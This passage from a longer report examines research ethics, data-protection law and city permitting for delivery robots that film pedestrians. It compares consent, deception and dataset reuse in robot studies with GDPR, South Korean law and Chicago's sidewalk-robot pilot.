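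### Is a hidden operator a deception?

The Cornell researchers acknowledge that their unseen operators could count as deception, but they considered the encounters with passers-by trivial. That is a reasonable point about harm, but it does not show that nobody was deceived. People who see a barrel roll up with nobody beside it will often assume it is driving itself, and the study relied on people not seeing the operators.

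Yu and colleagues went further by putting an "on delivery" sign on their robot, which had nothing to deliver, so that people would not take it for a research prototype. One participant helped because someone's delivery might be late, and four said they thought they were helping to train the robot's algorithm. They helped for reasons that were false, although it took only a minute or two and most of the people interviewed had enjoyed it.

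The Common Rule allows deception in some studies. Its exemption for harmless experiments does not cover people who are deceived unless they agreed beforehand to be misled, but a board can still approve such a study by waiving or altering consent. The board should consider what the hidden person can see and hear. In Sydney, a researcher was listening to people who thought they were talking to a machine. Hiding the Cornell operators was less intrusive because they could not hear the barrels' microphones live, although the barrels were recording.

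Telling people the truth after an interview would have taken little effort. The Sydney interviewers handed out a printed information sheet but did not explain the hidden operators in person, because the interviews were so short. Neither team could correct the impression of people who had already walked away.

### Is it enough to ask afterwards?

Once a robot has recorded someone, that person can no longer consent to being recorded, but they can still consent to researchers keeping and using the video. In one respect this consent is better informed than consent given beforehand, because the person knows what they did in front of the camera. It only works if the researchers delete the video when someone says no.

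Asking for consent also depends on reaching people. The Cornell interviewer could not speak to everyone, and 65 interviews cannot cover 274 interactions unless many of them involved the same people. Some of the video the team analysed therefore probably shows people who never gave an answer. The researchers add that people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview, so those most likely to object were the hardest to ask.

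A stricter team could keep video of an interaction only if the person says yes. This would protect people who leave without agreeing, but it would also fill the study with people who like robots, and a designer might conclude that the public is happier with robots than it is. For a brief encounter with a robot trash barrel, a better compromise is to remove faces and voices from the interactions without consent before analysing them, and to publish recognisable images only of people who agreed. Asking afterwards would not be enough if the robot had touched people or recorded private conversations, because deleting the recording would not undo the intrusion.

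### What happened to the pedestrian datasets

Researchers often share video so that others can check their results or train software on it, but once they do, they may have little control over its use. In March 2014, a team led by the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi filmed part of Duke University's campus with eight fixed cameras. Its dataset, Duke MTMC (for "multi-target, multi-camera"), contained 85 minutes of video from each camera, with labels tracking more than 2,000 people across the cameras. It became a standard test for software that recognises the same person in different cameras' footage.

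The artist and researcher Adam Harvey found that researchers at surveillance companies and a Chinese military university had used Duke MTMC. The *Financial Times* reported on such datasets in April 2019, and Tomasi took Duke MTMC offline soon afterwards. Duke said that the project had departed from what its ethics board approved, because Tomasi had filmed outdoors instead of indoors and had put the data online for anyone instead of giving it to people who requested it. He apologised publicly to those he had recorded. Around the same time, Stanford withdrew Brainwash, a set of webcam images from a San Francisco café.

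Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the copies people already have. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that versions of Duke MTMC stayed available after it was withdrawn and that researchers kept publishing papers based on them.

Duke's board had set limits that would have helped, but the Common Rule might not have required them. Students crossing a campus can expect to be seen, so a plan to film them outdoors might well have passed. The rule also exempts later research that uses identifiable information once it is publicly available, so anyone who downloaded the Duke videos could study the students without asking them. A plan to publish recordings deserves at least as much scrutiny from a board as the filming itself.

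Some recent robot datasets have tighter controls. The Cornell team gives its trash barrel recordings only to people who request them, the same arrangement Duke's board had approved. A recipient can still make copies, but the university knows whom to contact if someone in the video objects. Other datasets, such as SCAND, are open for anyone to download. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin released SCAND in 2022, with 8.7 hours of data from robots that people steered through crowds.

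Duke MTMC was used to train software to recognise a person it had seen before, while the newer SCAND is meant for teaching robots to move politely among people. That does not require knowing who the people are, so faces are easier to remove without spoiling the data. However, a robot often films people from closer than a camera on a building does, so an unblurred robot dataset could be more revealing than Duke's.

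### Why a company usually needs no ethics board

A delivery company that repeated the Cornell study with its own money would usually need no ethics board, because the Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Pennsylvania health system Geisinger notes in its summary of the revised rule that a university's formal promise to the government now covers only federally conducted or supported research. Many universities still review all their human research under their own policies.

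Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, regardless of funding. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, but they do not cover a food-delivery robot. A company's tests may fall outside the definition of research if the company only wants to improve its own product and does not plan to contribute to general knowledge.

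In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people. Cornell's ethics board had decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The university researchers worked on the resulting data, and the users did not know they had been in a study. A robotics laboratory could use a delivery company's video in much the same way.

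The best argument for closing the gap is that the woman walking her dog has the same interests whoever films her. A company may also film far more people than a university and keep the video longer, which strengthens Mollen's complaint about the unequal rules. The Congressional Research Service says, more narrowly, that policymakers might examine whether the Common Rule should apply to the reuse of identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether the rule's protections are sufficient.

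But extending the rule to companies would help her less than it seems. Walking a dog in public is not private behaviour, so a company that only filmed her might still not need her consent. Under the rule, ethics boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so a board could consider whether a test might hurt her, but not whether her street should have fifty robots in five years.

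There are also practical objections to requiring board review. Boards review planned studies, but a fleet's software may change every few weeks, and it would often be hard to tell an experiment from an update. Companies that had to seek approval for generalizable research might publish less. The rule requires a board to have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and bars anyone with a conflicting interest from reviewing a project, but a company could still choose a board known to approve studies readily.

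These objections are weaker when a company experiments on people directly. Suppose it programmed half its robots to beep at pedestrians and half to wait, then compared how quickly people moved aside. Cornell would have had to submit that plan to a review board, and there is little reason to exempt the company. Data protection law and city permit conditions are better suited to ordinary filming because they can apply for as long as the fleet operates.

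The federal government is not moving towards wider coverage. A 2015 proposal, summarised on JD Supra, would have extended the Common Rule to all clinical trials at American institutions that receive federal money for research on people, but the final version left this out, and the extension would not have covered sidewalk robots anyway. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering a revision that would expand exemptions for some low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage, and *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports that HHS was still working on the proposal in September. If the wider exemptions cover studies like Cornell's, the gap will narrow because universities will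 have to ask less often.

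## What do European and South Korean law require of a robot that films in public?

A company that films pedestrians in the European Union or South Korea needs a legal ground, even if it does no research and no ethics board reviews its plans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act works in a similar way, and in 2023 parliament added an article about moving cameras. Under both laws, an operator can usually film people on the street without asking first, but it must tell them, and they have some power to refuse.

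### Why European operators seldom rely on consent

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for handling personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and legitimate interests. A delivery company has a contract with its customer but not with the people its robot passes on the street. The public-task ground suits a city department that cleans the streets under a statute. For a private company filming passers-by, only consent and legitimate interests are realistic.

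Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must give it through a statement or another clear action. The regulation's preamble says that silence and inactivity do not count, which rules out anything like Locke's tacit consent. The company must be able to prove that each person agreed, and must make it as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on video devices in January 2020. It concluded that consent could justify systematic monitoring only in exceptional cases, because a camera films an unknown number of people at once. It also said that walking into an area marked with a camera sign is not consent.

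Asking the woman for consent could even mislead her, if she said no and the company kept the video anyway on another legal ground. Consent works better when the company knows whom it is filming and can do without anyone who refuses, as with a volunteer who walks back and forth in front of a robot to test its brakes.

### The legitimate interests test

A company can rely on legitimate interests if it needs the data for its own or someone else's lawful purpose, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as three conditions, and the company must meet all of them.

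The purpose of filming has to be lawful and specific, so "improving our services" is too vague. Delivering a meal without hitting anyone easily qualifies. Making money can qualify too, as the CJEU accepted in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. For security cameras, the EDPB expects a real problem, such as past thefts or damage. A fleet operator can show this if people have kicked over its robots or tried to steal them.

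Next, the company must need the data, meaning that it could not reasonably achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. In a 2019 case about cameras in a Romanian apartment block, the CJEU said the owners should consider whether the cameras could run only at night, or obscure areas that did not need watching. A delivery robot probably needs a colour camera, since LiDAR cannot tell a red light from a green one, but it does not need to store images to steer. A remote pilot has to see that someone is standing at the kerb but does not need to recognise them. Starship blurs the video it sends to its remote assistants, which makes it harder for a competitor to claim that its pilots need to see faces clearly.

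Then the company has to balance its interest against the interests of the people in the video, with particular care for children. The preamble to the GDPR gives weight to what people can reasonably expect. Someone who notices the camera on a delivery robot would expect it to help the robot steer, but wouldn't expect the company to build a library of how pedestrians walk. The company also has to consider how the recording affects people. An image that the robot discards within a second has almost no effect on the woman, whereas a month of stored video from her street could show when she leaves home and who visits her.

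The company has to repeat the test for each purpose. Navigating without storing footage should pass, and so should keeping a short clip after a collision. Training the robot to avoid pedestrians has a good chance of passing if the company blurs faces first. The case is weaker if faces are left unblurred, because the company would have to explain why blurred ones were not good enough. If the company wants to reuse footage for a new purpose, it also has to assess under the GDPR whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. Teaching the same robots to stop sooner is close to navigation, unlike selling the video to an advertising company.

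The weakness of this test is that the company itself judges whether it passes. A company whose fleet systematically monitors public streets on a large scale must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the risks and how the company will address them. It has to consult the regulator before filming only if a high risk remains despite those measures, and it does not have to publish the assessment. Regulators can later fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but they may not know what a robot's software keeps until someone complains.

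### Objecting to an operator that does not know who you are

When a company relies on legitimate interests to use people's data, Article 21 lets them object for reasons relating to their particular situation. A woman who has left a violent partner, for example, might not want any record of where she now lives. The company must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. She can object to the use of her data for direct marketing without giving a reason.

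The EDPB's video guidelines apply the right to object strictly. Unless it has compelling grounds, an operator must either be able to stop processing a person's data immediately when they object, or film only in a restricted area that citizens have no right to enter and where everyone has agreed beforehand. A sidewalk never qualifies as such an area. A robot that switched off its cameras when someone objected might run into them, so avoiding a collision is surely a compelling ground. That ground does not necessarily justify keeping the video once the robot has passed.

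Finding the right video is the harder problem. Under Article 11, a company that does not need to identify people for its own purposes does not have to collect more information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it is unable to identify the person making a request, it may decline to act, although that person can supply more information to help. This rule protects privacy, because without it a company would have to learn the names of everyone it filmed.

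In practice, the woman can write to the operator that she passed a particular street corner at about ten past eight on Tuesday, with a brown dog. If the operator stores the time and place of each clip, it can find her footage. If it blurs everyone and deletes the location, it cannot, but then there may be little left to object to. The worst case is a company that keeps clear faces in a training set without recording where each came from, because it can truthfully say that it cannot find her.

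It would be better for the company to delete every clip from that corner between 8:00 and 8:20 than to search the whole archive for her face, which would require measuring the face of everyone else in it. The company would lose a few minutes of footage and would not need to know who she was.

### The Stockholm body cameras

People can object to being filmed only if they know it is happening. In Case C-422/24, decided on 18 December 2025, the CJEU considered when a company must tell people that it is filming them. The case involved ticket inspectors, not robots.

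Stockholm's public transport company, AB Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL), began giving its inspectors body cameras in 2018 to document assaults and protect staff, according to Euro Security's *European Court of Justice establishes clear rules for body cameras*. The cameras recorded images and sound throughout each shift. They overwrote the recording after one minute unless the inspector pressed a button, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026). Inspectors pressed it when they issued a fine or felt threatened.

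Sweden's data protection authority fined SL 16 million kronor, about €1.42 million, for several breaches of the GDPR. Of that, 4 million kronor was for not telling passengers enough about the filming. According to *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026), a first court upheld the fine, but an appeal court held that the authority had applied the wrong article. The Supreme Administrative Court then asked the CJEU which article applied.

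The question was whether SL had collected the data from the passengers themselves. If it had, Article 13 required SL to inform them at the time of filming. If it had obtained the data from another source, Article 14 applied, which usually allows up to a month to inform people and exempts cases where doing so would take disproportionate effort. Under Article 14, SL could have argued that it was unable to contact passengers afterwards, since it would rarely have known the names of the people its inspectors filmed.

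SL argued that the collection was indirect. The CJEU disagreed, holding that observing a person is collecting data directly from her. The distinction depends on where the data comes from, and a passenger in front of a camera is the source of the images, whether or not she knows she is being filmed or does anything to provide them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) quotes the judgment's warning that the opposite reading would risk "hidden surveillance practices", since a company could film people without telling them at the time.

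The CJEU allowed ticket inspectors to give notice in layers, an approach it took from the EDPB's video guidelines, so they need not recite a privacy policy before each check. A warning sign can carry the most important information, and the company can provide the rest in full somewhere easy to reach, such as a web page or a leaflet. *GDPR* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, lists the full information, which includes who is responsible and how to contact them, the purposes and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, and the rights to see it and have it erased.

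The CJEU's ruling in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026) formally covers only "a body camera worn by ticket inspectors on public transport". Euro Security reads it as a binding standard for every wearable camera in public spaces, which overstates what the court decided. But it is difficult to think of a good reason for a court to treat a robot's camera differently from one worn by a person. A delivery robot's camera collects images directly from the pedestrian, who does no more to provide them than the passenger filmed by an inspector did.

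SL's cameras recorded on a one-minute loop and discarded most of the footage, but SL still had to give notice. A robot operator that deletes images quickly has a much better case on necessity and balancing, but if its robots capture recognisable people even briefly, it may still owe them notice.

The layered notice would be harder to deliver with a robot than with an inspector. SL could hang signs at station entrances, and a passenger could ask the inspector about the camera. The EDPB wants people to be able to read the sign before they enter the filmed area, but a robot's filmed area moves with it. If a robot and a pedestrian walk towards each other at 1.4 metres per second each, and she can read the sign from four metres away, she has less than a second and a half to read it before they meet. Signs at the edge of a delivery zone would help, as would a light or symbol that people learned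 to recognise from further away.

### When the robot is in someone's home

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". A man who films his daughter's birthday party does not have to give the guests a privacy notice, and the same is true if his household robot films it and stores the video in its own memory.

The CJEU interpreted the exemption for purely personal activity narrowly in 2014, in a case about František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family home had been attacked. He put a camera under the eaves that filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police to identify two suspects, but the court held that the filming was not purely personal because it covered a public space. By the same reasoning, the exemption covers a robot that only vacuums the living room, but not one that films the neighbours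 while carrying rubbish to the kerb. The second robot's owner is responsible for the filming under the GDPR, but may well be able to rely on legitimate interests, as the court suggested Ryneš could.

The GDPR's household exemption protects the robot's owner but not its manufacturer. According to its preamble, the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a manufacturer that receives video from the robot and uses it to train its software needs its own legal ground. The manufacturer's contract is with the owner. A dinner guest has not agreed to anything in the app, and the owner cannot consent for her.

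It is less clear whether the maker must inform her at the time. If the robot sends video straight to the maker's servers, the maker seems to be observing her directly, as SL observed its passengers. If the robot stores the video and the owner later chooses to send a clip with a fault report, the maker could argue that the owner is a separate source and that Article 14 applies. Most of these problems would disappear if the robot processed images on board and sent none out by default.

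A home robot that happens to film a cleaner, carer or nanny while it loads the dishwasher is probably still part of household life. If the owner goes through the recordings to check how long the cleaner spent on the bathroom, he is using them as an employer, which is much harder to call purely personal. The cleaner also has less freedom than a guest to leave or complain.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the rules on AI training?

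The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU law, in November 2025. As of late October 2026, the part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. Another part, which postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

On 21 October, the EU's member states, meeting as the Council, agreed on their negotiating position on a change to the GDPR. The change has not passed, because the Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), wrongly wrote that the states had passed it, and called their decision "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and expects Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Two weeks earlier,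 Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as far apart.

The Council's text would add an article stating that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. People would keep the right to object. Companies already rely on this ground for training, but its legality has been disputed. The change would settle that dispute in principle, but a robot operator would still have to show that it needed the footage and had weighed the interests of the people in it.

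The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have taken some pseudonymised data (data altered so that it no longer identifies a person without extra information) out of the GDPR. The Council rejected the narrower definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but added rules on pseudonymisation and new safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI. The definition may matter more to pedestrians than the article on legitimate interests. Under the Commission's version, a company might have been able to obscure people's faces and treat the rest of the video, including their clothes, gait and front doors, as outside the GDPR.

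### Article 25-2 of South Korea's act

South Korean lawmakers wrote a separate rule for moving cameras, so courts don't have to adapt the one for fixed cameras. The *Personal Information Protection Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2023) defines a mobile visual data processing device as one that a person can wear or carry, or that can be mounted on a movable object, to film people or things. This covers body cameras, smart glasses and the cameras on delivery robots. The government sets the details by decree. Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices* gives the four paragraphs of Article 25-2 in English.

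Paragraph 1 begins with a ban. Anyone who operates such a device for work may not film people, or things related to them, in public places where the images amount to personal information. It then lifts the ban in three situations:

1. The operator has one of the ordinary grounds for collecting personal information in Article 15(1) of the act. Consent is one of these, and a contract and legitimate interests are others.
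2. The operator clearly shows that it is filming and the person does not refuse. This applies only if the filming is unlikely to infringe the person's rights unduly and stays within reasonable limits.
3. A government decree permits a comparable case.

The second situation is an opt-out, and it comes closer than anything in the GDPR to what a pedestrian might want. She can refuse without giving a reason or writing to anyone. The opt-out also corrects one fault of tacit consent on a sidewalk, because silence counts only after the operator has told people about the filming. But she has only a few seconds to refuse, and the paragraph does not describe how to refuse to a machine. A human camera operator would understand a hand held up to the camera, but a robot's software has to be built to recognise it.

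Her refusal may also protect her less than it seems. The operator can no longer rely on the opt-out, but it might turn to legitimate interests under Article 15(1) instead. Korean law is stricter here than the GDPR, since the operator's interest must clearly override the person's rights. Filming her to steer around her would probably meet that test, but keeping images of her face for training after she had waved the robot away probably would not.

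Paragraph 2 forbids filming in places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms, where it could seriously compromise people's privacy. The ban applies to everyone, whether or not they are working, even if the people filmed have been notified or have agreed. The only exception is for lifesaving and first aid, as defined by decree. A cleaning robot in a shopping centre would therefore have to navigate the toilets without a camera or leave them to human cleaners.

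Paragraph 3 requires the operator to make the filming known by means such as light, sound or a signboard. This range of signals suits robots quite well, because a sound can reach a blind pedestrian and a light works after dark. The duty applies in all three situations that an operator can rely on, so a company with legitimate interests still has to signal that it is filming.

Paragraph 4 applies some of the rules for fixed cameras to mobile ones, namely those in Article 25(6) to (8) on security measures, a policy for running the cameras, and contractors. It leaves out Article 25(5), which bans using a fixed camera to record sound or pointing it somewhere other than its original target. The ban on repointing would not suit a robot, which cannot keep its camera pointed at one place, but it is harder to defend leaving out the ban on sound, because a robot can come much closer to a private conversation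 than a camera on a wall.

### From the 2024 guide to the 2026 amendment

In 2024 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), published a guide to applying the new article. Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI* describes the guide, under which self-driving cars should show on the front and both sides that they are filming and for whom. Companies that want to train AI on video of the public from cars or delivery robots should, in principle, pseudonymise it first, for example by pixelating faces. A company that could not avoid using the original video could apply to the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that exempts new products from certain rules for a limited time and on conditions.

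Companies found this too restrictive. When members of the PIPC visited Hyundai Motor's robotics laboratory in May 2026, staff complained that it was hard to get people's consent in advance and to secure original data for training, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Will Personal Data Be Collected and Protected in Physical AI?*. Their concern about the data is reasonable. A robot trained only on pixelated heads may be worse at judging whether a pedestrian has seen it, because pixelation hides where people are looking. The sandbox was also a poor basis for a long project. It runs for two years, or four at most, according to 방 (2026), *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*.

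On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that makes a permanent exception. From 9 March 2027, a company that has lawfully collected personal information for one purpose may use it unaltered to develop AI, if the PIPC approves. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), writing about the text that a parliamentary committee had adopted in May, sets out three conditions:

1. Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop.
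2. The company has adequate safeguards for handling the data.
3. The AI serves the public interest, the interests of the people concerned or others, or a wider social interest, and the use carries a significantly low risk of unfairly harming anyone's rights.

The PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) describes the conditions differently, with an "or" between the difficulty of using altered data and the public interest, as if either were enough. The "or" is probably a slip, because the document is an unofficial translation, and both Shin & Kim and 방's Korean report on the day of the vote say that all the conditions must be met. A robot company that relied on it could be seriously misled into thinking it could apply by showing only that pixelated video made its robots worse, without showing that anyone else would benefit.

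According to 방, the PIPC will decide on applications for approval within 30 days if the case is of a new kind and within 15 if it resembles an earlier one. A company whose plans carry high risks, such as those involving sensitive information, must assess those risks first. The PIPC will publish who applied and a summary of any risk assessment, which gives outsiders more to examine than the GDPR does. It can attach conditions, monitor compliance and stop the processing if a company breaks the conditions or obtained approval by fraud.

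The government has not yet settled the details. A draft decree is open for comment from 23 November 2026 to 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화*). Companies would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy it once they no longer needed it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*).

The amendment also exempts approved uses from several ordinary rules, including Article 25-2. Shin & Kim's summary does not explain how far this exemption goes. Since it covers only information that a company has already collected lawfully, the sensible reading is that a robot must still give notice and accept refusals on the street, and that the exemption applies only to later use of the video. If the woman refused and the robot filmed her without any other legal ground, the company did not collect her image lawfully and may not use it in the model. The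 company would first have to find and remove her image from the footage, and nobody outside the company would know whether it had done so.

### What a pedestrian can do

Suppose the woman with the dog meets the same delivery robot in Hamburg and then in Seoul.

| What she wants | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| To know about the filming | A warning sign at the time, with fuller information within easy reach | A light, sound or sign |
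| To refuse on the spot | She can object, normally with a reason, and the operator weighs it | She can refuse without a reason, but the operator may have another legal ground |
| To have the video deleted | She can ask, but the operator may be unable to find her | She can ask, but not once the operator has pseudonymised the video |
| To keep it out of AI training | She can object, and the operator must show compelling grounds to continue | She can refuse the filming, but from March 2027 the PIPC may approve training on unaltered video |
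| To complain | National data protection authority or court | PIPC, mediation or court |

South Korean law gives a passer-by more protection at the moment of filming, provided the robot can understand her. In Seoul she can refuse with a gesture, while in Hamburg she has to give a reason, find an address to write to, and remember when and where she was filmed. After filming, European law protects her better. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, so the operator must go on justifying its use of the pixelated video. Korean law removes most of her individual rights over such data, including access and deletion.

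Korean opinion seems to favour notice and refusal. In an online discussion that the PIPC held in 2026, 94% of 1,333 participants thought that plain notice and the ability to refuse at any time mattered more than consent in advance, and 88% had seen repeated requests for consent become a formality (최, 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표"*). The participants had chosen to take part, however, and were discussing consent in general, not robots. On a website, people can refuse by clicking a button already on the screen. The PIPC plans to announce wider reforms in December 2026 that would let companies handle ordinary personal information with fewer requests for consent, while keeping separate consent for sensitive information such as health and biometric data.

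## Who decides whether delivery robots may use and film a sidewalk?

In the United States, states and cities decide whether a delivery robot may use the sidewalk, and the company operating it makes most of the decisions about its video. Companies there generally do not need a legal ground to film the street, as they would in Hamburg or Seoul, but they do need permission to operate robots on the sidewalk. A city could limit what the robots record as a condition of that permission.

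### What American law says about filming and listening

People on a public street have little legal claim to privacy in what anyone there can see, and the First Amendment gives some protection to filming in public. State law still restricts some uses of the images. In Illinois, customers sued Coco and Serve in October 2026 under the state's biometric privacy law, as Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*.

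Recording sound is legally riskier than filming. The federal Wiretap Act lets people record a conversation if one participant consents, but a robot that picks up two neighbours talking is not a participant. The act protects speech only when the speakers can reasonably expect that nobody will intercept it, so it may cover a couple talking quietly on their porch but not friends shouting across the road. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, which excludes any conversation the speakers could expect someone to overhear or record. Illinois forbids secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent.

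It is uncertain how courts would apply these laws to a passing robot. A company could argue that it never meant to record anyone's words, and that a robot with a sign about its microphone is not recording secretly. The second argument is much weaker without a sign, because few people would guess that a delivery robot has a microphone. Serve Robotics acknowledges in its Australian privacy addendum that laws on listening devices may apply to its robots, but its main notice, which covers American streets, does not mention such laws.

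### What the permits cover

Virginia passed the first state law on delivery robots in 2017, and other states followed. Cities set many of the detailed rules. San Francisco restricts the robots, and Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*.

Chicago regulates delivery robots through an "emerging business" permit, for companies that its ordinary licences do not cover. McDevitt (2025), in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, explains that these permits last two years, are meant to be non-renewable, and let a company operate as an experiment. City code reserves them for businesses that may endanger public health, safety or welfare. The terms require robot companies to report injuries. City offices also review monthly reports from the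 companies, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), but neither duty limits what the robots film.

In Los Angeles, the transportation department's (LADOT) *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* requires companies to renew their permits every year and allows the city to change the terms. In a council motion, the City of Los Angeles (2025) listed the subjects its rules cover. The list includes insurance, speed, hours, fleet size, sidewalk access and data-sharing, but not pedestrians' privacy. Data-sharing usually means that companies give information to the city, which doesn't limit what they collect.

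Culver City, which is mostly surrounded by Los Angeles, approved a one-year delivery robot pilot on 10 August 2026. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that the robots will operate under service agreements, so the city can still add recording rules to those agreements.

Cities may be reluctant to restrict recording because the data is useful to them too. The Los Angeles motion looks at using data from the robots to improve the city's infrastructure records, and Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that other cities are exploring data-sharing. A map of broken paving would help wheelchair users and needs no pictures of people, but Serve also collects pedestrian movement patterns, which a transport department might well want.

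### Chicago's pilot

Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed the delivery robot pilot in July 2022, according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). Coco's robots began deliveries in the West Loop, River West and Fulton Market in December 2024, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). The company's permit was due to expire six months later, at the end of May 2025.

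Alderman Walter Burnett, a city council member, proposed renewing the permit for two years. The city's licensing department told McDevitt that this would give the city and Coco more time to "test the viability" of the business. The transportation department had instead described testing whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the sidewalk. Coco's business could prove viable even if its robots failed that test. The proposed ordinance also allowed the robots to carry advertising.

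The Daily Line reported that the council's licensing committee approved the renewal. Chicago City Council's *Summary of Reports of the Committee on License and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the committee sent it to the full council for its meeting of 21 May 2025. City officials have since said the pilot will end in May 2027, which fits a two-year renewal.

Serve joined Chicago's delivery robot pilot in September 2025, covering 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Josh Robertson, who lives on the North Side, liked the idea of robots until one came towards him and his family with its headlights on and they stepped out of its way. He started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it had published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. He had hoped for 250 signatures.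 By 17 February 2026 he had more than 3,600, according to the campaign website's *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (No Sidewalk Bots, 2025).

The most common complaint was that robots stopped in the middle of the sidewalk or crosswalk, CBS News reported. People also described trouble getting past them with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, and a few described collisions. Some signers worried about surveillance.

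More than 900 people had used the petition's incident form by February. Coco and Serve had reported a handful of safety incidents to the city in 2025, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, which reprints a *Chicago Tribune* article. People used the petition's form to report worries as well as accidents, and those who sign a petition against robots are more likely to have had a bad experience. The companies' reports would not include a wheelchair user who turned back without telling anyone. The city's new option for complaints on 311, its non-emergency phone line, may eventually give a better count than either.

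Early in 2026 both companies wanted to expand in Chicago's 1st Ward, which includes parts of Wicker Park and Logan Square. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting with residents on 2 February, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). Residents asked about access, safety and the companies' hoarding of data. La Spata then circulated an online survey that drew about 500 responses, nearly 83% of which strongly disagreed with expansion, according to Wilkins's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*. La Spata's own newsletter, *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), gives the figure as 83.7%.

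La Spata kept both companies from expanding but let Coco stay in the small area east of Wood Street where it already operated, so that headline overstates what happened.

The survey is weak evidence of what the whole ward thinks. A Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so about one in a hundred answered, and those who disliked the robots had more reason to take part. Even so, some 400 people strongly opposed expansion and fewer than 100 did not, and an alderman can reasonably act on that. But the survey asked about expansion, not filming, so it is unclear whether the same people would accept robots that stored no video. Democratic approval also cannot replace each person's consent. If 83% had welcomed the robots, a woman whose wheelchair could not get past one would have had the same complaint.

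On 22 March a Serve robot drove into the glass side of a bus shelter in West Town, and on 24 March a Coco robot hit another shelter a few miles away. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the dates. Robertson said he was thankful that nobody had been hurt.

Coco said it was the first time one of its robots had hit a structure like this in more than a million miles of deliveries. The companies had to pay for the repairs. La Spata said that "two in seven days is not great", while Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what worked and what needed to improve. The mayor's point is fair for broken glass, which the companies could replace within days, but it would have been harder to make if someone had been sitting in the shelter.

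CBS News reported in late 2025 that Chicago's delivery robot pilot would run "through at least May 2026" and could not continue past May 2027 unless the council acted. The city did not end the pilot in May 2026. On 31 August, several Coco robots crowded a sidewalk on a runner's route. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that Coco blamed an error that made the robots reroute at the same time as they left their station.

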